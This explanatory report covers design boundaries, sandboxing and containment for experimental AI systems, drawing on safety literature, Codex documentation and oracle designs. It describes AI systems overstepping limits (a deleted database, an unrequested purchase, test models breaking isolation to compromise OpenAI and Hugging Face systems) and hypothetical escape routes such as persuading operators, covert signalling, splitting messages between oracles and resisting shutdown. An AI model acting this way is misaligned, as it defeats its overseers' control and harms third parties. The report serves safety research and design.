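# Scope Restrictions and Design Boundaries for Experimental AI Systems

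## What a design boundary is

A design boundary is a limit that developers build into an AI system, or into the computers around it, to make a given kind of action unavailable whatever the system tries. Developers use these limits mostly for experimental systems, which are models and agents that are still in training, in testing or in use by the developer's own staff, and that nobody has yet shown to be safe for general release. An agent here is a language model inside ordinary software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools, memory and instructions so it can work through a task in many steps.

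Design boundaries mostly deny three powers. A system without external action cannot affect anything outside its task environment, so it cannot send a message or change a live website. A system without self-modification cannot change its own weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), code, instructions, grading or safeguards. A system without persistence keeps no memory, process, copy or goal after its task ends.

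Design boundaries are older than AI agents. Operating systems have long prevented one program from accessing another's files, and security engineers follow a rule of least privilege, giving each program only the permissions its task needs. An engineer can read a conventional program's code to learn what it might do, but nobody can yet do that reliably with a large neural network, so the boundary has to block actions that its designers did not anticipate.

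### Ability, access, permission and tendency

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes four concepts that arguments about limits on AI often confuse. A capability is a behaviour that the system can perform under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources. An affordance is something in the environment through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a machine that runs its code. A permission is an authorisation to use a capability through an affordance. A propensity is what the system tends to do in real conditions of use.

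Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and a comment in the project files includes a request that whoever fixes it email the maintainer. The agent has the capability to do this, since a script that sends mail takes a few lines in most programming languages. But if its machine has no network connection and no mail account, the agent lacks the affordance to send the email, and the missing connection is a design boundary.

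The developer could instead leave the connection open and train the model to decline to email strangers, which targets its propensity to send such emails. The restriction then depends on what the model does each time the question comes up, including when someone has planted text in a file (a prompt injection) to convince it that the maintainer has already agreed. A version of the model without the refusal training would send the email. Without the connection, the model could not send it in either case.

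Removing the mail tool alone would achieve much less, because an agent that can run code on an open network can write its own mail program. Stix and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which a system with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate resources to itself or escalate its own privileges. One affordance can supply others, so a boundary has to cover the other routes to an action as well as the obvious tool for it.

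Permission is the hardest of the four to classify. Stix and colleagues point out that a system may be able to open a social media site and read posts without permission to publish, or have permission to publish but no access to the site. If software checks permission when the system acts, lacking permission is much like lacking a tool, and "affordance" in its wider sense includes permissions enforced this way. If the permission exists only as an instruction, compliance depends on the system's propensities. Stix and colleagues cite two cases from 2025. One AI system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as buying goods, but the training failed in this case.

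*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states this point more formally. It distinguishes the set of actions an agent can technically produce (*K*), its assigned role (*R*), and the ceiling of authority that a user or organisation has declared for it (*A*). Neither *K* nor *R* can raise *A*. A model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to construct a trading order and request its execution, so the check belongs at the point where the order would take effect. Otherwise, the restriction would depend entirely on the model's propensity to stay in its role.

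Sources differ in how they use "capability" and "affordance". The set *K* above includes the agent's tools and credentials, so it combines the two. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses "capabilities" for the actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has, and reserves "affordances" for the system's components and design. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of July 2025 under the EU's AI Act, is closer to Stix and colleagues. It lists skill at using tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance, though it also counts release strategy and the level of human oversight as affordances.

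The difference between ability and tendency is also a measurable one. Psychometricians commonly model the chance that a test-taker succeeds at a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this shape is wrong for propensities, where too much can be as bad as too little, and they replace it with a hill:

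P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and A scales the peak to 1. If u goes to infinity, so that no amount is too much, the formula reduces to the ordinary capability curve. One example offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is best, with an expected value of $15, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. However good its arithmetic, an over-cautious model will wrongly take the $10, and a reckless one will wrongly take the 1% chance of $500.

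The team then shifted the propensities of six families of language models in both directions. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capabilities and propensities together predicted it better than either alone. The propensities were mild (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, a willingness to make claims about things the model does not know), so the result extends to refusals of dangerous requests only by analogy. Still, the finding makes it hard to treat a capability score as a forecast of behaviour. It also shows that people can deliberately shift a model's tendencies, which matters for any limit that depends on those tendencies.

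### The parts of a boundary

A well-specified design boundary states which system it covers, what operation it denies, which layer enforces the denial and who may grant an exception. A statement such as "The agent has no internet access" is usually too vague to test. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, is a useful example because it covers all four points in some detail.

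A design boundary rarely covers just the model. Codex runs the commands its model generates inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to what someone has expressly provided. OpenAI specifies that the sandbox applies to the commands Codex spawns as well as to its built-in file operations. Otherwise, an agent with no network access of its own could write and run a script that connects. Apps the user has linked give the agent a separate route. For example, it could send email through a linked mail account without running a shell command. The safeguard there is that Codex can ask for approval when the app's tool declares side effects. Codex might therefore still be able to send email even when the commands it runs have no network access.

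A design boundary must also define the operation carefully. In Codex, local commands by default have no network access and can write only to the active workspace, which includes temporary directories. Some folders in the workspace stay read-only, including those that hold the project's version history and Codex's own configuration. Protecting the configuration folder also prevents a limited form of self-modification. Web search has a separate setting. By default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so an agent whose commands have no network access may still read text from the web.

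Codex relies on the operating system to enforce its limits, using Seatbelt on macOS and bwrap and seccomp on Linux. These mechanisms block an operation regardless of what the model has written or concluded. An additional approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI distinguishes between what Codex can technically do and when it must ask, which is close to the distinction between affordance and permission.

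A boundary that looks strict can be loose if it allows exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user decides on exceptions by default and can approve a single action or that type of action for the whole session. The user can also route requests to a reviewer agent, which denies critical-risk actions and blocks the request if the review itself fails. Administrators can restrict which reviewers are available. A single command-line flag turns off both the sandbox and approvals, though OpenAI does not recommend this. The boundary therefore restricts the agent much more than the user, which is reasonable for a product but would be a strange choice for a system its own developer does not trust. The reviewer agent is also a model, so any exception it grants depends on that model's tendencies.

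### Why experimental systems are a special case

In a released product, trained refusals and outer limits can back each other up. An experimental system may have only the outer limits.

One reason is that its training is unfinished. Each round of training changes the weights, so a test of last week's version is weak evidence about this week's. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) observes that developers readily accept a lot of self-modification during training, then constrain it for validation and deployment. It also warns that changing a well-validated system just before deployment may void the whole validation effort. A model still in training routinely changes after it has been tested. A firewall rule does not need retesting just because the model's weights have changed, although a more capable model may need a stronger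 firewall.

The other reason is that testers remove safeguards on purpose. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, so evaluators who want to find out the worst it can do need to remove the refusal. Under the European Commission's chapter, signatories give evaluation teams suitable access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version where one exists, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Evaluators must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and match the tools it is likely to have in use. The system being tested therefore has realistic tools and very little trained restraint, and is pushed to use its full abilities. The chapter acknowledges that such access can create security risks and calls for measures against them.

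OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI had kept for internal use. OpenAI separately described reduced-safeguard runs by two outside testing partners that also reached the public internet. A design boundary is thus specified as "unavailable whatever the system tries", but whether a particular boundary meets that specification is an engineering question with a different answer for each model.

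### Two ways of classifying the limits

The 2019 survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues was written to show developers which design choices affect safety, and it groups the known ones by where they arise. The first group is internal to the system: whether people can interpret its goals and behaviour, whether it persists, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it is disposed to modify itself. The second group covers how the environment can affect the system: adaptation through feedback, access to its own code or reward mechanism, access to its input and output channels, and the operator's ability to intervene. The third group covers how the system can affect its environment: embodiment, such as a robotic hand or control of a car's steering, and reliance on the system to prevent harm.

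Persistence, as they define it, means operating for long periods without a reset. A long-running system can detect slow patterns and benefit from patient exploration. But it also has more time to drift from its specification, encounter conditions unlike those of its training, suffer component failures, and carry out long-term strategies that an operator has overlooked.

Self-modification appears in the list twice, as a propensity and as an affordance. The propensity is a disposition to self-modify. According to the survey, it may arise in any long-term planner in a sufficiently open environment, as a case of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means. The affordance is access to the system's own code or reward mechanism, which a developer can withhold without determining whether the disposition exists. The survey also grades self-modification,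 from systems that start afresh with every input, through those where a fixed algorithm updates the learned weights, to those that can rewrite any part of their code. The lowest grade also rules out memory, so at that end ruling out self-modification is nearly the same as ruling out persistence.

The list, which was not presented as exhaustive, has gaps for the purposes of this report. It has no explicit entry for an agent that sends email or edits a website, and the closest entry to that kind of external action is embodiment. It also offers no way to weigh one characteristic against another.

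In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start instead with the claims developers make when arguing that a system is safe. They derive several types of claim from a review of 112 studies. One type, which they call "capability-limited", is that the system is safe because there are things it cannot do. They divide these claims into control-based ones, which depend on outside or architectural design choices, and intrinsic ones, which depend on the model itself.

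| Claim | Example from Lee and colleagues | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Control-based: actuation-limited | Cannot issue direct commands to industrial equipment | Links to the equipment |
| Control-based: access-limited | Cannot connect to external databases or the internet | Network rules and credentials |
| Control-based: tool-use-limited | Can execute only approved tools in an isolated environment | Tool list and sandbox |
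| Control-based: modality-limited | Processes text only | Input and output interfaces |
| Intrinsic: knowledge-limited | Cannot retrieve or deduce anything outside the approved knowledge base | Retrieval settings, and the model's behaviour |
| Intrinsic: goal-limited | Cannot initiate tasks or alter parameters without explicit human instruction | Scaffold, write access, and the model's behaviour |

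The name "capability-limited" is a little unfortunate, because most of the control-based claims restrict the model's affordances and leave its abilities alone. The distinction between intrinsic and control-based claims is a good one, and Lee and colleagues apply it strictly to refusals. A claim is intrinsic if the model declines a request because of its training, and control-based if a filter or other wrapper produces the refusal. A user might see the same message in both cases, but a hostile prompt that persuades the model to comply would leave a separate filter in place.

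The goal-limited claim mixes an intrinsic limit with design boundaries. Lee and colleagues define it as the absence of persistent goals, self-modification ability, or independent task initiation beyond a defined session, and they treat all of these as intrinsic. Only the absence of persistent goals clearly is. Whether a system can change its own parameters depends largely on whether any process it controls has write access to them, which an engineer can inspect and revoke. Whether it can start a task unprompted depends partly on the scaffold, since a model that runs only when a person calls it has no opportunity to do so. A developer making the combined claim could support it with a file-permission check and offer no evidence about goals. Splitting the claim gives two design boundaries, which can be tested by inspection and attempts to break them, and one statement about the model's dispositions,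 for which evidence is much harder to get.

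## Why limit a system by construction

The case for limiting an experimental AI system by construction is that no one can establish much about what it is disposed to do. If developers could do so reliably, they would need few design boundaries, because they could test for bad tendencies, train them away and connect the system to whatever its job required. The oldest argument for building in limits concerns goals.

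### Harm without a harmful goal

Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification, unless designers explicitly counteracted those tendencies. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed a similar idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations.

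An agent whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, has more computers and better algorithms, and hasn't been given a different goal. It therefore has a reason to seek these conditions, even if it isn't hostile to anyone. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and, having made them, keeps using spare resources to check the count, because each check adds a little certainty and has no downside for the agent.

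The three powers that design boundaries mostly deny correspond fairly closely to these intermediate goals. A system needs external action to acquire computers, may need self-modification to improve its algorithms, and needs persistence to still be running next year. A developer who denies all three does not have to find out the system's final goal. Bostrom adds that convergence does not make an agent's specific actions predictable, since the agent may find routes that people would not think of. That is a reason to block a whole class of operation, such as all network traffic, instead of a list of known bad plans.

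It is harder to keep a system from persisting if it can copy itself. Bostrom points out that a software agent able to duplicate itself may have little reason to preserve any particular running copy, and more reason to preserve its goal. Ending the process when the task ends would achieve little if the agent had already left a copy, or instructions for a successor, somewhere else.

The thesis is weaker as a forecast than it first looks. The survival argument assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, which an agent built for a ten-minute task may not have. Bostrom himself allows that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and that one without the technology to exploit resources cheaply may not bother to acquire them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom counsels humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its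 means. Whether an AI system would want to improve itself is also disputed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes the view that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

The argument for boundaries holds despite these qualifications because it requires only that the incentive is plausible and that nobody can rule it out for the system at hand. But the thesis does not help estimate how often a real model will act on such an incentive.

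### What developers can check

Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. "Never produces a harmful output" is such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that the theorem does not cover structural properties, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, because one can count the states. Whether a computer has a network card, or whether a process holds a password, is also a structural question.

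Testing a system on a finite set of inputs does not show that it will behave correctly on others. Suppose a verifier certifies a system if it behaves correctly on every input in a test set. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a system that passes this test but behaves wrongly on every input outside the set. If the verifier later enlarges the set and the system has changed in the meantime, the same construction works against the larger set. This is an existence proof that assumes the test set is known in advance, and Gumbau Mezquita does not suggest that such a system is likely to arise by accident. However, a model that could tell tests from real use would come close to being such a system.

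A related result concerns monitors, programs that watch another program step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* gives examples of rules a monitor can enforce, such as "only Alice can read this file" and "send no message after reading this file", and of rules it cannot, such as "every request gets an answer" or a rule that one value must not correlate with another. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) found that the standard class of enforceable rules included some that no monitor can enforce. A developer worried about leaks can use a monitor to stop an agent from sending anything after it has read a secret, but not to ensure that outgoing messages carry no trace of the secret, because that rule is about correlation.

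The checkability argument is weakened by the fact that what engineers can check is rarely what matters. They can easily confirm that a machine has no network card, but whether it can affect anything outside itself depends on physics, every piece of software in between, and the people who read its output. OpenAI's test systems were shown in July 2026 to be able to affect things outside themselves. Connections are still easier to check than intentions, because engineers know how to list a machine's connections and attack each one, and they have no equally good procedure for intentions.

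### Harms that nobody can undo

If a developer wrongly grants a system a power, the system may publish private data or wire money to a stranger, and resetting it at the end of an episode does not reverse those effects. Wrongly withholding a power from a safe system is easier to correct, because the developer can grant it the next month and lose only a month of usefulness.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes (human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment) from disasters that people could recover from, however severe. They insist that severe disruption alone does not show that a permanent outcome would follow, and that each step towards one needs its own evidence. Most mistakes by today's agents are far less serious, and many can be fixed by restoring a backup. The irreversibility argument therefore supports strict limits on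 some actions much more than on others. For example, an agent allowed to edit a copy of a project needs less restraint than one allowed to delete the original.

Withholding a power can also cause irreversible harm. A patient could be harmed because a hospital system lacked permission to send an alert, and granting permission later would not undo that. Waiting to grant a power is useful only if developers learn something in the meantime, and good conduct inside a boundary is limited evidence about conduct outside it. Bostrom describes an agent that cooperates because cooperation serves its goal, and that would stop as soon as something else served the goal better. Developers could not foresee that change from its record of cooperation.

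### How much control to cede

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face connect limits to how much control people hand over. They set out five levels of agent.

| Level | What the model does | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on the program's flow | People control everything |
| Router | Chooses between paths in the program | People decide how functions work; the system decides when they run |
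| Tool call | Chooses a function and its inputs | People decide what functions run; the system decides how |
| Multi-step agent | Controls repetition and whether the program continues | People decide what functions exist; the system decides which to run, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Creates and executes new code | The system controls everything |

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, then sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They judge that more autonomy increases the risk for flexibility, privacy, safety and security, and brings both risk and benefit for assistiveness, efficiency and relevance. They also expect errors to compound. A multi-step agent can keep building on its own mistake, whereas a router that misjudges a request takes one wrong path.

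Mitchell and colleagues argue against the highest level mainly because an agent at that level writes and runs its own code. It can therefore create breaches that developers did not foresee, and possibly override human control altogether. At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can access, so they can, for instance, block communication with third parties. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. A system with authority to launch would have left no time for that comparison.

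This is a reasoned judgement about risk, since Mitchell and colleagues did not measure accident rates at each level. They also find no clear benefit in full autonomy, yet report that assistiveness increases with every level, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. They acknowledge that supporters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability or more, expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that people should keep some control even over AGI, but this does not settle how much of the benefit would be lost by keeping that control.

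The definition of the top level matters even more. The table defines a fully autonomous agent as one that creates and executes new code, while the text adds that it can do so "beyond predefined constraints". OpenAI's Codex, which writes and runs new code inside a sandbox, is therefore at the top level under the table's definition but below it under the text's. The text's definition is better, and under it a design boundary is what separates a semi-autonomous agent from a fully autonomous one. That definition also weakens the claim about the first four levels, because a sandbox can block network access for code that no developer has seen.

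### A simple model of expected loss

A rough formula shows how these arguments fit together. For one task and one route to harm, let

L = p × q × D,

where L is the expected loss, p is the chance that the system makes a harmful attempt, q is the chance that the boundary fails given an attempt, and D is the damage within the system's reach if it fails. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and they assume that any attempt succeeds when there is no boundary.

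| Illustrative case | p | q | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open connection | 1% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Open connection, better refusal training | 0.1% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Original model behind a boundary | 1% | 2% | $1,000,000 | $200 |
| Same boundary, fewer credentials inside | 1% | 2% | $50,000 | $10 |
| Same again, with refusals removed for testing | 50% | 2% | $50,000 | $500 |

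Training changes p, isolation changes q, and engineers can reduce D by removing credentials, capping spending or keeping backups out of the system's reach. For an experimental system, p is the factor developers know least about, and testers may raise it on purpose by removing refusals, as in the last row. Without any boundary, that test would have an expected loss of $500,000. Boundaries also make a system less useful, which the formula omits. In the third row, the boundary saves $9,800 per task compared with the open connection, so it is worth having if the lost usefulness is worth less than that.

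The probability q applies to a single attempt. If q is 2% and a system makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The true figure could be much lower if the system repeats the same blocked command, because those attempts are not independent. Trying a hundred different routes might come close to 87%. Developers also have to estimate q again for each new model.

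Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one universal risk equation, because different kinds of harm work differently. That warning applies to the formula used here. A person can misuse a system that has almost no autonomy, and a society could become dependent on AI without any system attempting harm. The formula also leaves out harm through permitted channels. For example, a coding agent can write bad code even without a network connection. And if D includes a permanent harm such as extinction, an average over many tasks is a poor guide, because no one could run the tasks that come after it. The model is useful mainly for comparing limits on one route at a time.

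### Whether containment is impossible

Several authors have used computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do, to argue that nobody can contain an advanced AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version, which relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case.

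Suppose a program called Harm can take any program R and input D and always determine correctly whether running R on D would harm people. Now take any program T with input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, when T has finished, carries out some action that harms people. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so running Harm on it would reveal whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

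To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any computer program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They define containment as a strategy that stops the system from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. The second half of that definition matters most, because a boundary that denies network access to every program, harmful or harmless, doesn't need to predict harm. The theorem rules out a perfect selective filter, one that allows every harmless action and blocks every harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that complete isolation is a different case, but object that people would lose the benefits of the system.

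*Superintelligence cannot be contained* also considers restricting the class of programs, but rejects the idea because problems such as epidemics and poverty require machines with general-purpose languages and powerful sensors. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, disputes this in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The paper's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones, whose behaviour they routinely predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. That suits coding agents badly, because their job is to run newly written programs. A sandbox that denies every program the same actions suits them better.

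In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) consider the restricted case of a neural network with a fixed number of layers, where one pass always finishes. If the input is L bits long, a verifier could in principle check all 2^L inputs, but this would take impractically long for any realistic L. The paper instead suggests using a judge function to check each output and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless dummy output.

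Putting the model in an agent can remove the guarantee. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that a scaffold may keep calling the model without ever stopping, and that judging single outputs does not judge the whole sequence. A hard limit on the number of steps ensures that the agent stops. This gives bounded episodes, one of the ordinary limits on persistence, a theoretical justification too. Melo and colleagues are clear that stopping does not make a system aligned. It makes it possible to determine whether the system is aligned, but somebody still has to write a judge function that captures what people want.

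Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a check covers only one fixed system. If the system can rewrite itself, no general algorithm can determine from its present safety whether the next version will be safe, and a lasting certificate is possible only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing. Gumbau Mezquita presents this as a limit on AGI, and treats isolation from networks as giving up generality for certainty. The developer of an experimental system may want to make that trade, and the result is a good argument for denying self-modification. Like the other theorems, the result covers arbitrary changes, so developers may still be able to stop the system after a particular change and verify the new version.

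Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, collects five obstacles to "complete control", defined as predicting all of an AI's actions and ensuring its safety in every scenario. Several of them have little to do with engineering containment. One is that a command such as "Disobey this order" is impossible to follow consistently, and another is that no set of rules fully captures morality. Neither makes it harder to build a system without a network card. Haider recommends giving up on perfection and managing the risk with imperfect containment, monitoring and human oversight. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly conclude that the error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful can at best be made arbitrarily small, but not zero. The case for boundaries does not depend on perfect containment, because the formula above already takes q to be greater than zero.

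### A system that searches for a way out

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, raises a different objection. It holds that an AGI should be designed never to come into conflict with its operators. Developers whose main safety plan is an airgap, which keeps a computer physically separate from outside networks, are running a search for ways to reach the internet and counting on it to find nothing. They would have to anticipate every kind of route, though the AI may be better than they are at finding them. Arbital's examples include an AI that produces mobile-phone signals through carefully timed memory accesses and one that persuades its operators to release it.

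On this view, developers should first build a system that would not try to act on the internet even if it had access. They should then add the airgap anyway, just as engineers put a containment shell around a reactor they do not expect to melt down. A second entry, Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, applies the principle to self-modification. If a system has a strong incentive to improve itself, it will by default look for ways past a simple block, so designers need to remove the incentive as well.

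Arbital calls implementing this principle reliably a major open problem and uses a shutdown button as an example. If the designer rewards the system for having a button, the system has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing it. If the designer also makes the system want the button pressed whenever people want it pressed, the system has a reason to influence what people want. If the designer makes it want to shut down after a press, it may first create another agent to finish the task.

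The repeated-attempts calculation shows why the principle is right that anyone planning to rely on a very capable system for years should worry about the incentive first. A persistent search for weaknesses can turn a small chance of failure into a large one, while a system with no incentive to search makes no attempts. But developers of an experimental system do not yet know whether the incentive is absent, and in some security tests they instruct the model to look for weaknesses. Arbital itself recommends an airgap for an AI under development.

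An escape attempt is also evidence. Arbital advises developers who see one to be astonished and to find out which of their assumptions failed. If the boundary records what it blocks, a harmless attempt can show them that p is higher than they had thought. A team that counts the blocked attempt as a success for the sandbox and restarts the run loses that information.

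## Systems that answer but do not act

One strict way to keep a system from acting on the outside world is to let it only answer questions, through a single output channel. AI safety researchers call such a system an oracle, a name that *Oracle AI*, a LessWrong wiki entry, credits to Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined how people might control an oracle, including physical confinement, which questions are safe to ask, and the risk that a clever oracle would manipulate its operators. They found considerable challenges even with this narrow design.

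Oracles are attractive because they give users information but leave the decisions to them. A doctor could ask an oracle which of three drugs is most likely to work, and the oracle would have no way to prescribe any of them. But the oracle can still affect the patient, because the doctor acts on its answer.

### Two safer oracles

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, and that release earns it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will then give that answer to any question. Operators could remove this incentive by switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer, but then it would also get no reward for answering correctly.

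Their counterfactual oracle is a way around this. An episode runs as follows:

1. Users ask about a quantity F that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random process decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer. This is an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do the users read o.
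5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic judge waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which gives the highest expected score when the forecaster reports its true expectation. If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of o = 6 scores −4 on average and an answer of o = 8 scores −8.

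Because the oracle earns rewards only in erased episodes, its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, since it has already shut down with a reward of zero by the time they read anything. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a diagram of causal influences. The actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

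Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In erased episodes, when nobody saw the prediction, company number i earned 26 − i. When people saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the oracle learns to predict 6, and the company then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people see the prediction. Over training, the network's error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in the others. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in the episodes where people saw its predictions would do better by predicting 10.5, because the company would then earn 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That accurate prediction would also have raised the company's profit by 75%.

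The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its answer were erased before anyone read it, which is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope the predictions will turn out false because someone acted on them. If the oracle predicts that a dam will fail, its readers can repair the dam. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the model world the system uses for planning, so users need not lose any real answers.

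The original design has some awkward requirements. The automatic judge must be impossible to manipulate. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Users must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, since only erasures provide feedback. If 1% of episodes end in an erasure, the oracle gets feedback on 100 of every 10,000 questions.

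Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that they have good reason to think are safe. One way to draw up the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

Information theory gives the size of this restriction. A bit is one yes-or-no distinction, and k bits can distinguish 2ᵏ messages. If a reader expects the i-th of N answers with probability pᵢ, the average information in the answer is

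H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

An answer chosen from N options carries the most information, log₂ N bits, when all N are equally likely. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most 1 bit, a choice among 32 companies at most 5, and a choice among 1,024 at most 10.

N has to include everything the oracle controls. If the oracle can also choose which second of a minute to say yes or no, it has 120 distinguishable messages, or about 6.9 bits, and silence is another message. Over a thousand questions, even yes-or-no answers can carry 1,000 bits, enough for a sentence of about twenty words.

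Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how short answers from two oracles could combine into a dangerous message. Suppose developers believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the oracles can each supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message that gets both released. To prevent this, the developers need to verify and reward the first half, and end that oracle's run, before they start the second oracle. The reward for each answer must also depend on that answer alone, or a single oracle could spread a dangerous message over several questions.

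The bit limit restricts how much an oracle can communicate, but a short answer can still do damage, since one bit is enough to tell investors to sell. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the worst questions for this design are ones where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. They prefer questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The design protects well against an elaborate argument for release, but much less well against one bad recommendation about something important.

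### Many services instead of one agent

Both designs assume that a single, extremely capable system produces the answers. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions whether anyone needs to build one. It describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with bounded resources and deliver a result. Together they could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services, without any one system pursuing long-term goals across the whole collection.

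A company looking for a new drug might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to predict toxicity. None of them needs the laboratory's budget or a memory of the other projects. The company could also ask several services with different designs about toxicity and compare the answers.

The weak point is whatever connects the services. If a program passes each result to the next service and the last one orders chemicals, the collection acts on the world even though most of its parts only answer questions, so the design boundary has to cover the connecting program too. Drexler took such worries seriously. A passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* describes the importance of agent-focused concerns as "assumed, not debated". His argument is more convincing as an account of what people could build than as a forecast,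 because the coding agents of 2026 mostly consist of one general model that a scaffold calls repeatedly, rather than a collection of specialists.

### The Scientist AI

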